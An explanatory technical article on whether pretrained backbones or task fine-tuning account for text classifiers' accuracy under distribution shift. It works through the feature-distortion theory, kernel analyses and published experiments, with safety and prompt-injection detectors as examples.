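# Pretrained embeddings and task-tuned classifiers under distribution shift

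## What is being compared, and how credit is divided between backbone and head

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text. Examples include spam filters, sentiment analysers and the safety filters that screen requests to chatbots. Most current classifiers have two parts. The larger part, the backbone, is a language model that has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text (pretraining). The smaller part, the head, learns from examples labelled for the task to turn the backbone's output into a label.

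Classifiers tend to do well on test data from the same source as their training data, called in-distribution (ID) data, and worse on data from elsewhere, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A change from ID to OOD data is a distribution shift. The claim at issue is that the accuracy that remains after such a shift comes mostly from the pretrained backbone, and that training the backbone further on the task either adds little to OOD accuracy or reduces it. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what is being compared.

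### One comment, from tokens to label

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a toxicity task with 448,000 online comments. One of them reads: "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses."

A tokeniser first cuts the comment into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer word such as "patronizing" may be split into two or three pieces. Splitting words lets a model represent any unknown word as a sequence of known parts, down to single characters (Arabov, 2026, *Natural Language Processing*). The backbone turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. By the upper layers, the vectors for "patronizing" can reflect that the sentence is about shopping, not condescension. A pooling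 step then reduces the token vectors to a single vector, the comment's embedding, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last.

The head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the embedding is (0.2, −1.1, 0.7), the weights are 1.5, 0.4 and −0.9, and the constant is −0.3, the sum is −1.07 and the score is about 0.26. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the label is "not toxic".

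Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write such a predictor as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where g_B is the backbone with weights B and v is the head. There are two usual ways to train it. Linear probing keeps B at its pretrained value B₀ and fits only v to the labelled data. Full fine-tuning starts from B₀ and updates B and v together by gradient descent.

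Both methods use the task's labels. Frozen embeddings can't classify anything until someone trains a head on them or writes a prompt that asks the language model for the label directly. The comparison is therefore better framed as how far task training may change the backbone than as pretraining against task training. The many options between freezing the backbone and retraining all of it include retraining only the last layer or two and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices alongside them. In the developer Brandon Behring's project on prompt injection (text that tries to override a language model's instructions), LoRA trained about 1.5 million parameters, while full fine-tuning would train about 149 million, according to the decision record *Full-FT OOD inference drop* (2026).

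The method used to read the label out of a frozen backbone also matters, sometimes as much as whether the backbone is frozen. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports in-distribution results for the same encoder under several read-outs. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the encoder reached 93.0% with no labelled examples, 87.9% with a linear probe and 94.2% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore gained 6.3 points over the probe but only 1.2 over using no labelled examples, which suggests that most of the knowledge was already in the backbone and the probe failed to extract it. On AG News, a news topic dataset, the probe did better than using no labelled examples, with 91.1% against 87.9%, and fine-tuning reached 92.9%.

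### Three comparisons

Behring summarized the claim in one line of the decision record: "pretrained backbone carries the OOD budget; fine-tuning consumes it". The claim about the backbone and the claim about fine-tuning need different experiments.

To measure the backbone's contribution, one compares a pretrained model with one that has had no pretraining. A frequent choice is a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a version built as a counterpart to a safety probe, using the same logistic regression but with weighted word counts in place of the backbone's activations. The text features still have to be chosen, and the best of the four text-only inputs in that paper was sequences of three to five characters rather than words. Because a bag-of-words model also differs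 from a language model in architecture, one can isolate the effect of pretraining by keeping the architecture and giving it random weights. With either baseline, a large gap on OOD data indicates that pretraining helps, but not whether fine-tuning would have helped further.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers train a probe on a pretrained backbone in one run, fine-tune the same backbone in another, and test both on the same OOD data. Kumar and colleagues did this for ten shifts between image datasets. Compared with the probe, fine-tuning raised average ID accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered OOD accuracy from 66% to 59%. They attribute the loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the embeddings of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. This design is the only direct test of whether tuning the backbone does harm, but it does not measure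 how much the pretrained weights contribute, because both runs start from them.

People also compare a large general model with a small specialised one, often because they have to choose which to deploy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for requests about biological weapons. They retrained only the last layer of a large model, and it performed about as well as a smaller, fully fine-tuned model at a quarter of the compute. This result is useful for controlling computing costs, but it is weaker evidence for the claim. The two detectors differ in size as well as in how much of the backbone the task data could change, so if the large model does better, its size may be the reason. The small model also had a pretrained backbone. When the team fully fine-tuned the large model, it still did slightly better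 than the version with one retrained layer.

### Dividing the credit

In a hypothetical example, a bag-of-words model gets 60% of OOD examples right, a linear probe on frozen embeddings gets 78%, and the same backbone after full fine-tuning gets 80%. The pretrained backbone accounts for 18 points of the 20-point improvement, and fine-tuning accounts for the other 2. If the fine-tuned model had scored 75% instead, the backbone would still contribute 18 points, but fine-tuning would subtract 3, leaving a total gain of 15.

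The baseline of 60 was a choice, however. With two equally common labels, guessing gets 50%, and one could as well start from there:

| Baseline (invented) | Frozen probe | Fine-tuned | Backbone's part | Fine-tuning's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, 60 | 78 | 80 | 18 of 20 points (90%) | 2 points |
| Bag of words, 60 | 78 | 75 | 18 of 15 points (120%) | −3 points |
| Chance, 50 | 78 | 80 | 28 of 30 points (93%) | 2 points |
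| Chance, 50 | 78 | 75 | 28 of 25 points (112%) | −3 points |

Starting from chance credits the backbone with ten points that were available from word counting alone. A stronger baseline lowers the backbone's share: against a word-and-character model at 74%, it would get 4 points of 6, or 67%. The order of the steps also matters. If the same network, trained on the task from random weights, reached 70%, pretraining would add 10 points, not 18, for someone who was going to fine-tune anyway. The percentage credited to the backbone therefore depends on the baseline and the order of the steps, not just on the model. Fine-tuning's contribution in points is the same in every row with the same probe and fine-tuned scores, which is a reason to prefer points to shares.

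A published division of this kind exists, though for ID data. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch and tested whether they could find who did what to whom in a sentence. Their score for pretraining's share is

E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random),

where F1 measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, and "random" means the same architecture with untrained transformer layers. Their largest model scored 26.1 with random weights, 44.7 frozen and 65.8 fully fine-tuned, which gives a share of 0.47. Measured from zero instead of from the random network, the same results would give 0.68.

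Across the four model sizes, pretraining's contribution rose from 12.1 to 18.6 points, but its share fell from 0.60 to 0.47 because fine-tuning's contribution rose faster, from 8.2 to 21.1 points. The "frozen" runs kept the transformer layers fixed but trained the token embeddings, the table of vectors at the model's input. The random baseline was trained the same way, so the subtraction is fair, but 44.7 is not the score of a fully frozen backbone.

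### Kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations, and a backbone may help in one and be useless in another.

The topic or source of the text can change. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and applied to GoodReads book reviews. Words of praise such as "beautifully" stay much the same, while the rest of the vocabulary changes. Pretraining should help here, because the backbone was probably pretrained on text about both films and books.

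In one kind of distribution shift, the proportions of groups change but the groups stay the same. In the toxicity task of Koh and colleagues, the groups are comments that mention particular demographics, some of them rare in the training data. The task measures accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that has learned to associate mentions of a religion with toxicity can do badly on this measure even if its average accuracy is high. Some of their other datasets combine this kind of shift with a shift to new domains, with images from later years and an uneven spread of regions.

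The format of the input can change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalise to very long ones. Part of this failure comes from the pooling step rather than the backbone, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the result when a probe averages over thousands of harmless tokens.

Finally, an attacker may cause the shift by searching for inputs on which the classifier fails and adapting to whatever the developer has done. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not much reduce the success of such adaptive attacks, so results on accidental shifts are poor evidence about deliberate ones.

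All this assumes that the right label for a given text stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the rule p(y | x) does not, from concept shift, where the rule changes. If a website decides that insults to politicians no longer count as toxic, embeddings of the comments won't contain the new policy, so someone has to supply new labels or instructions.

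Whether an input counts as OOD also depends on which training data it is compared with. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) treats pretraining, training and test data as three distributions, with possible shifts between any of them. A comment from a new forum may be unusual relative to the head's training set but ordinary in the pretraining corpus. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes pretrained features that work well for both ID and OOD inputs, and they suggest pretraining on unlabelled inputs of both kinds as one way to get them. Much of what people call OOD accuracy could therefore be accuracy on kinds of input that are new only to the head.

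Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a separate problem from generalisation. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's known labels, such as a question about the weather put to a banking assistant. Generalisation means assigning the correct known label despite the shift, for example when a toxicity filter is used on a new forum. The survey cites experiments by Uppaal and colleagues in which frozen pretrained models detected OOD inputs better than fine-tuned ones when the OOD and in-distribution inputs came from different datasets. This result does not show that frozen models generalise better, because a model can detect that a comment is unusual and still give it the wrong label.

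### AUROC and false positives

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common each label is, so many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example (such as a toxic comment) higher than a random negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the classifier scores positives lower than negatives more often than it scores them higher.

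This number can be misleading for safety filters. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, and it has to be very low because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms to catch at most 100 real cases. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Production systems are designed for lower rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

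AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates too high for the filter to be usable. A filter that scores 10% of harmless requests above every harmful one, and the other 90% below them all, has an AUROC of 0.90 but catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another filter might score half of the harmful requests above everything else and scatter the rest at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, but it could catch half of the harmful requests with no false positives.

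A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), whose tests leave out one dataset at a time during training, reports that an existing detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. The false-positive rate can also change under distribution shift. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same filters flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder test.

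Behring's project shows how the choice of baseline affects whether AUROC scores support the claim. In *prompt-injection-detection-prototype*, word counts scored an AUROC of 0.371 on types of attack and harmless text absent from training, a frozen probe scored 0.515, and the LoRA-tuned version of the same backbone scored 0.383. The scores were low because the test set contained harmless text written to resemble an attack, and real attacks without the usual phrases, so detectors that had learned the phrases ranked many pairs the wrong way round. The pretrained backbone gained 0.144 over word counts and tuning then lost 0.132 of that gain, which closely matches the claim. But the frozen probe scored only 0.015 above chance (0.5), so hardly any ability to tell attacks from harmless text survived the shift, and the backbone deserves very little credit.

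## Theory: how fine-tuning can damage features that would have transferred

In Behring's project, tuning the backbone removed most of the improvement that pretraining had brought over word counts. A loss of this kind needs explaining, because full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights as a linear probe and could in principle leave them unchanged and learn the same classifier. Kumar and colleagues analyse a network simple enough for exact proofs, and attribute the damage to the backbone changing while the head is still learning.

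### A network with two linear layers

Their backbone is a single matrix B, which turns an input x of d numbers into k features. With a head v of k weights, the predictor given earlier becomes

f(x) = v · Bx.

The network predicts a number instead of a label, and training reduces the sum of squared errors. The true answers follow a rule of the same form, y = v★ · B★x, so one ideal set of features, B★, works for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Pretraining supplies a starting matrix B₀ close to B★.

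The span of the training inputs is the set of all inputs that one can build by scaling and adding them. It covers only part of the input space. Kumar and colleagues suggest rough sizes of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions. Some OOD inputs lie partly outside the span.

For one training example, with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

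2 (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ,

which is the error, times the head, times the input. Gradient descent changes B only by subtracting multiples of such terms. Now take an input u at right angles to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i. Each of these terms gives zero when multiplied by u, so the features of u stay at B₀u however long training lasts. The features of the training inputs do change.

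All inputs share one head. Fine-tuning fits that head to the new features of the training inputs, so the head makes errors on u, whose features haven't changed. If fine-tuning scaled every feature equally, the head could compensate by scaling its weights inversely. It can't compensate for a change that affects only some inputs, which the theory calls feature distortion.

### An example in two dimensions

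An example with two inputs and one feature is small enough to work by hand. It is modelled on a diagram in the paper, but the numbers are invented. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The pretrained feature is B₀ = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), which points in the same direction as the true weights. Every training input lies on the first axis, where x₂ = 0, so the training data contain no information about how x₂ affects y. The head v starts at 0.

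A linear probe keeps B₀ fixed and fits only v to the training data. This requires 0.71v = 1, so v = 1.41 and the overall weights are (1, 1). The probe is right on both axes after training on one, because the pretrained feature gives the two inputs equal weight.

Fine-tuning can't change the second entry of B, which stays at 0.71. It changes v and the first entry, b, at the same time. With very small steps (gradient flow), v² and b² grow at the same rate, so v² − |B|² keeps its starting value of −1. The second entry contributes 0.5 to |B|², so b² − v² = 0.5. Training ends when vb = 1, which gives b = 1.13, v = 0.88 and overall weights of (1, 0.62). The training error is zero, but the prediction for the input (0, 1) is 0.62 instead of 1, an error of about 0.38.

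The head stopped at 0.88 because b also grew and contributed to the fit. The head needed to reach 1.41 to get the second axis right. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the second weight rises from 0 towards 0.62 and never exceeds it.

In LP-FT, fine-tuning starts from the probe's head, v = 1.41. The training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and nothing moves. The weights stay at (1, 1). Other starting values show how much depends on the head:

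| Head at the start | Final weights | Error on the unseen axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.62) | 0.38 |
| 1 | (1, 0.80) | 0.20 |
| 1.41 (the probe's) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1.37) | 0.37 |
| −1 | (1, −0.80) | 1.80 |

All five runs fit the training data perfectly. In the last run, the head starts with the wrong sign. Fine-tuning corrects the fit by reversing the feature on the training axis, which permanently leaves the other axis with the wrong sign.

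### The general bound

Kumar and colleagues prove that something similar happens in any number of dimensions. Their Theorem 3.3 gives a floor under the OOD error of fine-tuning at every moment t of training:

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w★‖) / (1 + ‖w★‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the average squared error on OOD inputs. The other quantities are:

- Σ, the average of xxᵀ over OOD inputs. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), measures how much the OOD data vary in the direction where they vary least.
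- θ_max, the largest principal angle between the directions that B₀ reads and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is zero if one of the features reads only directions that the training data cover, and the floor then disappears.
- k, the number of features.
- w★, the true weights of the whole network, with length ‖w★‖.
- φ, the misalignment of the starting head v₀, defined by φ² = |(v₀ · v★)² − (v★ · v★)²|. A random or zero head usually makes it large.
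- ε, a limit on the distance between B₀ and B★ once one has rotated B★ to match as well as possible.

In the two-dimensional example, cos θ_max is 0.71, k is 1, ‖w★‖ is 1.41, φ is 2 and ε is 0. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions with σ_min = 1, the floor comes to 0.24, and the actual error was 0.38. (The theorem formally requires at least one more input dimension. A third input with no effect on the answer supplies it and changes none of the numbers.)

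The proof starts by assuming that the OOD error is small at some point during fine-tuning. The features outside the span have not changed, so the head must be close to v★ to map them to the correct outputs. The general version of the conserved quantity, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ, links any change in the head to a change in the features. If the head moved far to reach v★, the features of the training inputs must have changed too, and v★ no longer maps those to the correct outputs. The network can therefore be accurate both inside and outside the span only if its head was well aligned at the start.

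The floor can be weak. Dividing by √k makes it ten times lower for 100 features than for one, and subtracting ε can push it below zero, where it is no constraint. Kumar and colleagues could not rule out that the error in the features and the error from fine-tuning cancel, so worse pretrained features might not raise the total error. They think this is unlikely, but it is easy to produce in two dimensions. The features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are equally far from the ideal (0.71, 0.71). With the first, the probe is off by 0.25 on the unseen axis and fine-tuning by 0.49. With the second, the probe is off by 0.33 and fine-tuning by only 0.27, because the probe overshoots and fine-tuning pulls the weight back.

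The cancellation matters less as the features improve. By Theorem 3.5, the ratio of the probe's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero as B₀ approaches B★, no matter when fine-tuning stops. The result excludes special cases in which the features align exactly with the training data or are orthogonal to it. If the pretrained features are imperfect, no head fits the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does. Under conditions similar to those of the theorem, fine-tuning therefore does better than the probe on ID data with probability 1 (Proposition 3.6).

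LP-FT is meant to combine the two advantages, but the proof for it, Proposition 3.7, assumes perfect features. Fine-tuning from a random head then always has some OOD error, while fine-tuning from the probe's head has none because, as in the example, there is no gradient to follow. With perfect features, though, fine-tuning is unnecessary. For imperfect features, Kumar and colleagues give no upper bound on LP-FT's error, so the evidence for it is experimental.

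### Ten shifts between image datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested ten varied distribution shifts, all involving images rather than text. In one, classifiers trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and were tested on brown bears and polar bears. In a third, they were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The team tried several learning rates for each fine-tuned model and chose among them by ID accuracy, without using the OOD data.

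| Training data → OOD test data | Fine-tuned (%) | Probe (%) | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| DomainNet, sketches → other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
| Satellite images, new continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
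| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 6.9 |

Fine-tuning was about two points ahead on ID data, but it scored higher on only two of the OOD sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to copy the original datasets closely. This fits the theory, because near-copies contain little outside the training data.

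Three of the ten shifts account for most of the average lead, and the median lead is 4.5 points. The largest lead is on DomainNet, but fine-tuning also did worse there on ID data (84.5% against 89.4%), so the result isn't a clean example of the trade-off. Kumar and colleagues think the lower ID accuracy may be due to the fairly small training set of about 20,000 images.

LP-FT averaged 85.7% on ID data, just above fine-tuning's 85.1%, and 68.9% on OOD data, higher than both other methods. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, because fitting the probe requires little.

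The team also tested the explanation against the possibility that fine-tuning merely overfits, in which case stopping it at the right moment should recover the lost accuracy. They stopped training at the point with the best OOD accuracy and chose the learning rate the same way, which a developer without OOD labels couldn't do. Fine-tuning's OOD accuracy rose to 61.3%, but the probe, given the same advantage, reached 67.1%.

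They then measured how far the embeddings of Living-17 images moved. Fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The OOD embeddings moved less than the ID ones, as expected, but the small size of the difference is a problem for the theory. In the linear model, the embeddings of inputs outside the span don't move at all, whereas fine-tuning moved these OOD embeddings 89% as far as the ID ones.

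Lower-quality pretrained features reversed the result. With an older backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning classified 71% of the OOD images in Living-17 correctly, and the probe 66%. The theory explains this, since the quality of the features limits how accurate a probe can be.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) reports a partial repetition by another group. The probe was again well ahead on DomainNet (80.1% against 45.2%) and Living-17 (81.2% against 71.7%). On the shift from CIFAR-10 to STL, however, fine-tuning beat the probe by 3.5 points, whereas the probe led by 2.7 in the earlier study. Gaps of a few points in either direction may therefore come from details of training, and the large gaps are better evidence.

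### The kernel account of language models

The proofs above don't apply to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they have many non-linear layers. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is usually used instead. One small training step on comment A changes the weights slightly, which also changes the score of comment B. The kernel value for A and B measures how much. It is the dot product of the gradients of the two comments' scores with respect to all the weights. Training on A shifts the score of B in the same direction if this value is large and doesn't change it if the value is zero.

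As long as the weights stay near their starting point, these values hardly change. Training then changes the model's output for B by a sum over the training examples, each weighted by the product of its current error and its kernel value with B. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel values stay constant throughout training. For a real language model, researchers compute them at the pretrained weights and assume that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far.

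Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used this approximation to study LP-FT. They split the kernel into two parts, P and F, so that

change in the scores of x = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label of example i and the predicted probabilities. P covers what the head learns from fixed features, and it is the same for a probe. F covers what goes through changes in the backbone. Writing V₀ for the starting head and J(x) for the way the embedding of x responds to the backbone's weights,

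F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ V₀ᵀ,

change in the embedding of x = η Σᵢ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

The head appears twice in the formula for F and once in the formula for the embedding. Doubling the head's weights therefore quadruples the effect of backbone changes on the scores but only doubles the movement of the embedding. A network with the doubled head can reach the same scores with about half the movement.

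This adds a second reason why LP-FT protects the features. The known reason is that a probe's predictions are already fairly accurate, so the errors δᵢ are small. The new one is that probing makes the head very large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as correct scores grow more extreme, and a probe can make them more extreme only by enlarging the head. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm (overall size) was 0.78 at the start, 0.78 after fine-tuning and 31 after probing.

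The formula alone doesn't show that a larger head reduces the embeddings' total movement, because a larger head also makes them move further in each step. The argument holds only if training slows once the scores are right, or if the developer lowers the learning rate, as people usually do in LP-FT. Tomihari and Sato therefore tested it by rescaling the head before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller movements, though results differed on the small CB dataset. A large head also makes a classifier overconfident, which they corrected by dividing all scores by a constant after training.

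It is unclear how closely the kernel describes real fine-tuning. On CB, which has only 225 training examples, a predictor built from the kernel got 79.8% of test examples right for fine-tuning, compared with 81.4% for real training. For LP-FT, the figures were 86.3% and 84.6%. These are close matches, since each difference amounts to about one of the 57 test examples. On three larger datasets, the kernel predictor did much worse than real training, but it used only 250 examples from each, so the gap is weak evidence that the kernel describes fine-tuning poorly.

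Tomihari and Sato also show that, for linear features and within this approximation, LoRA's F is nearly a constant multiple of the F for full fine-tuning. LoRA may move the features less because that constant is small, but the analysis gives no reason to think it moves them in a safer direction.

### What happened on text

Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews and then tested it on three other sentiment datasets. The averages over those three are calculated here from their results:

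| Method | Movement of ID embeddings | ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7 | 56.4 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 88.9 | 57.1 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2 | 54.8 |

The probe came last on ID data and on all but one of the OOD sets, the reverse of what happened with images. Most of its deficit came from SST-5, a set of film reviews, where it got 56.8% right and full fine-tuning got 72.5%. Fine-tuning was ahead by about two points on the other two sets.

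LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on two of the three OOD sets and by less than a point on average. Results varied by one to three points between runs, so this is hardly evidence of an advantage. The table also gives little support to the idea that less movement means better OOD accuracy. LoRA moved the embeddings five times as far as LP-FT and had the best OOD average. LoRA after probing moved them the least of all the tuned models and had the worst OOD average.

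As with the images, full fine-tuning moved OOD embeddings almost as far as ID ones. The distances were 18.0, 16.8 and 18.4 on the three OOD sets and 19.4 on Amazon, but distance alone doesn't show whether a move was harmful. Fisher's discriminant ratio is a more direct measure. It is higher when embeddings of different classes lie further apart relative to the spread within each class. Full fine-tuning raised it on all three OOD sets, for example from 16.9 to 22.6 on SST-5, so in this experiment training on Amazon reviews made the backbone's features better suited to unfamiliar reviews. A purely linear backbone could not have improved its features for inputs outside the span of the training data.

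### Staying close to the pretrained model

Starting with a good head is one way to limit how far the backbone moves. One can also penalise movement. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a term to the training loss,

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ the current ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For squared-error loss they prove that after training time t the weights have moved by no more than

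2 L E₀ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ.

L limits how quickly the outputs can change as the weights change, and E₀ is the error on the training data before fine-tuning. Without a penalty, the bound on how far the weights can move is 2LE₀t, which grows as long as training continues. With a penalty of strength λ, the weights never move farther than 2LE₀/λ. The paper then bounds the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which gives the kernel account a firmer basis than assuming that the weights stay close. Too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning the task.

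The limit also suggests why a good starting head matters. LP-FT begins with a lower E₀, which should make the weights move less, although the large head produced by probing raises L and has the opposite effect. The theorem doesn't show whether accuracy survives a shift, because it compares the two models only on the training inputs. Its limit on the difference between them also grows with training time, even with a penalty.

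### Reusing the pretrained output layer

Fine-tuning can start from a head built from the language model's existing output layer instead of a random one. The output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In prompt-based tuning, the developer writes the task as a text to complete, such as a comment followed by "This comment is", and compares the scores of two words, say "toxic" and "harmless". The head is then the difference between the output layer's weights for those two words, so there is no new layer to learn.

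Pretraining fitted this head and the backbone to each other. If the model already labels many comments correctly from the prompt, the errors δᵢ start small, and fine-tuning initially changes the backbone little. In terms of the two-layer model, φ is probably smaller than for a random head. This is an inference from the theory, not a proven result. The closest support in Kumar and colleagues is a suggestion to initialize the last layer of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, with the classifier obtained by comparing images with class names.

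Earlier work suggests the same. According to Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, Malladi and colleagues proved in 2023 that prompt-based fine-tuning can follow the kernel description under certain conditions, and found that the description fails in some cases and that a meaningful prompt was critical. The choice of words should matter for the same reason. "Toxic" is a common word with a settled meaning, but a safety filter may have to enforce a category that its owner has just defined, and the vocabulary may have no word for it. The pretrained output layer would then be a poor starting head, and probing first might work better.

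### How well the assumptions fit text classifiers

The theory requires pretrained features from which a linear head can predict the labels well. RoBERTa's features often didn't meet this requirement. With a probe, it scored 57.7% on RTE and 64.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 74.7% and 78.7% after fine-tuning. These are ID results, but they show that the pretrained embeddings were not close to the ideal B★, and when features are poor, the theory gives no reason to prefer a probe. Kumar and colleagues expect the advantage of probing to grow as pretraining improves. RoBERTa is a small model from 2019, so its results may be a poor guide to the backbones of 2026.

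The theory also requires OOD inputs that lie outside the span of the training data. In the linear model, one can check this from the inputs. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent to the inputs is the set of gradients that enter the kernel. For a backbone of 149 million weights, like the one in Behring's project, each gradient has 149 million dimensions. Three thousand training examples with three classes can span at most 9,000 of them, which leaves most dimensions outside the span. However, any two English comments pass through the same layers and share many words, so their gradients probably overlap a good deal. Kumar and colleagues mention extending the theory to this setting as future work.

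A more varied training set should reduce the problem. In the linear model, each new training input that is not a combination of earlier ones enlarges the span, and once the span includes every direction that B₀ uses, the lower bound on the OOD error disappears. Fine-tuning on examples from twenty sources should therefore do less damage than fine-tuning on the same number of reviews from one shop.

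The assumption of linear layers fails outright. In both the image and the text experiments, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of OOD inputs nearly as much as those of ID inputs. Feature distortion could still occur in a milder form if the two sets of embeddings moved in different directions. But a deep network can also carry an improvement over to inputs it was not trained on, as RoBERTa seems to have done with film reviews. The theory therefore establishes that fine-tuning can do harm and under which conditions, but experiments are needed to determine whether it harms a given text classifier.

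### Simple features that work only in training

The distortion account also assumes that the training data determine the right rule, at least for the inputs they cover. Often a simpler rule also fits the data. Neural networks tend to rely on simple features when these are enough to fit the data (simplicity bias), and those features may be shortcuts.

Trivedi and colleagues tested this with artificial images that they call dominoes. Each one joins a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, but in training the digit matches the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of cases, so a network can do very well by reading the digit. In the hardest test, the photographs come from STL10 and the digits are random:

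| Digit matches class in training | Probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

The fine-tuned network got about 98% or more right on STL10 photographs whose digits still matched the class. Its failure on the random test therefore came from having learned to classify by the digits rather than from the new photographs. The probe's 77% shows that the backbone had good features for the photographs before fine-tuning, which is also why retraining only the last layer can help when a shortcut is present.

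Reducing distortion is not enough here. LP-FT did better than the probe when the digit was right in 95% of cases, because fine-tuning could learn from the exceptions, but it did slightly worse at 99% and 100%. LP-FT starts from what the probe has learned. If the probe already fits the data by relying partly on digits, the remaining gradient does little to make the network use the photograph more.

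On ordinary images, the best method also depended on how much the backbone needed to change. Trivedi and colleagues measured the change with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of embeddings have the same structure. For CIFAR-10, the dataset that needed the most change, full fine-tuning reduced CKA to 0.68 and LP-FT reduced it to 0.79. The fully fine-tuned model correctly labelled 74.3% of blurred or otherwise corrupted images, against 69.2% for LP-FT. It was also much better at recognising images that belonged to none of the classes, with an AUROC of 1.00 against 0.65.

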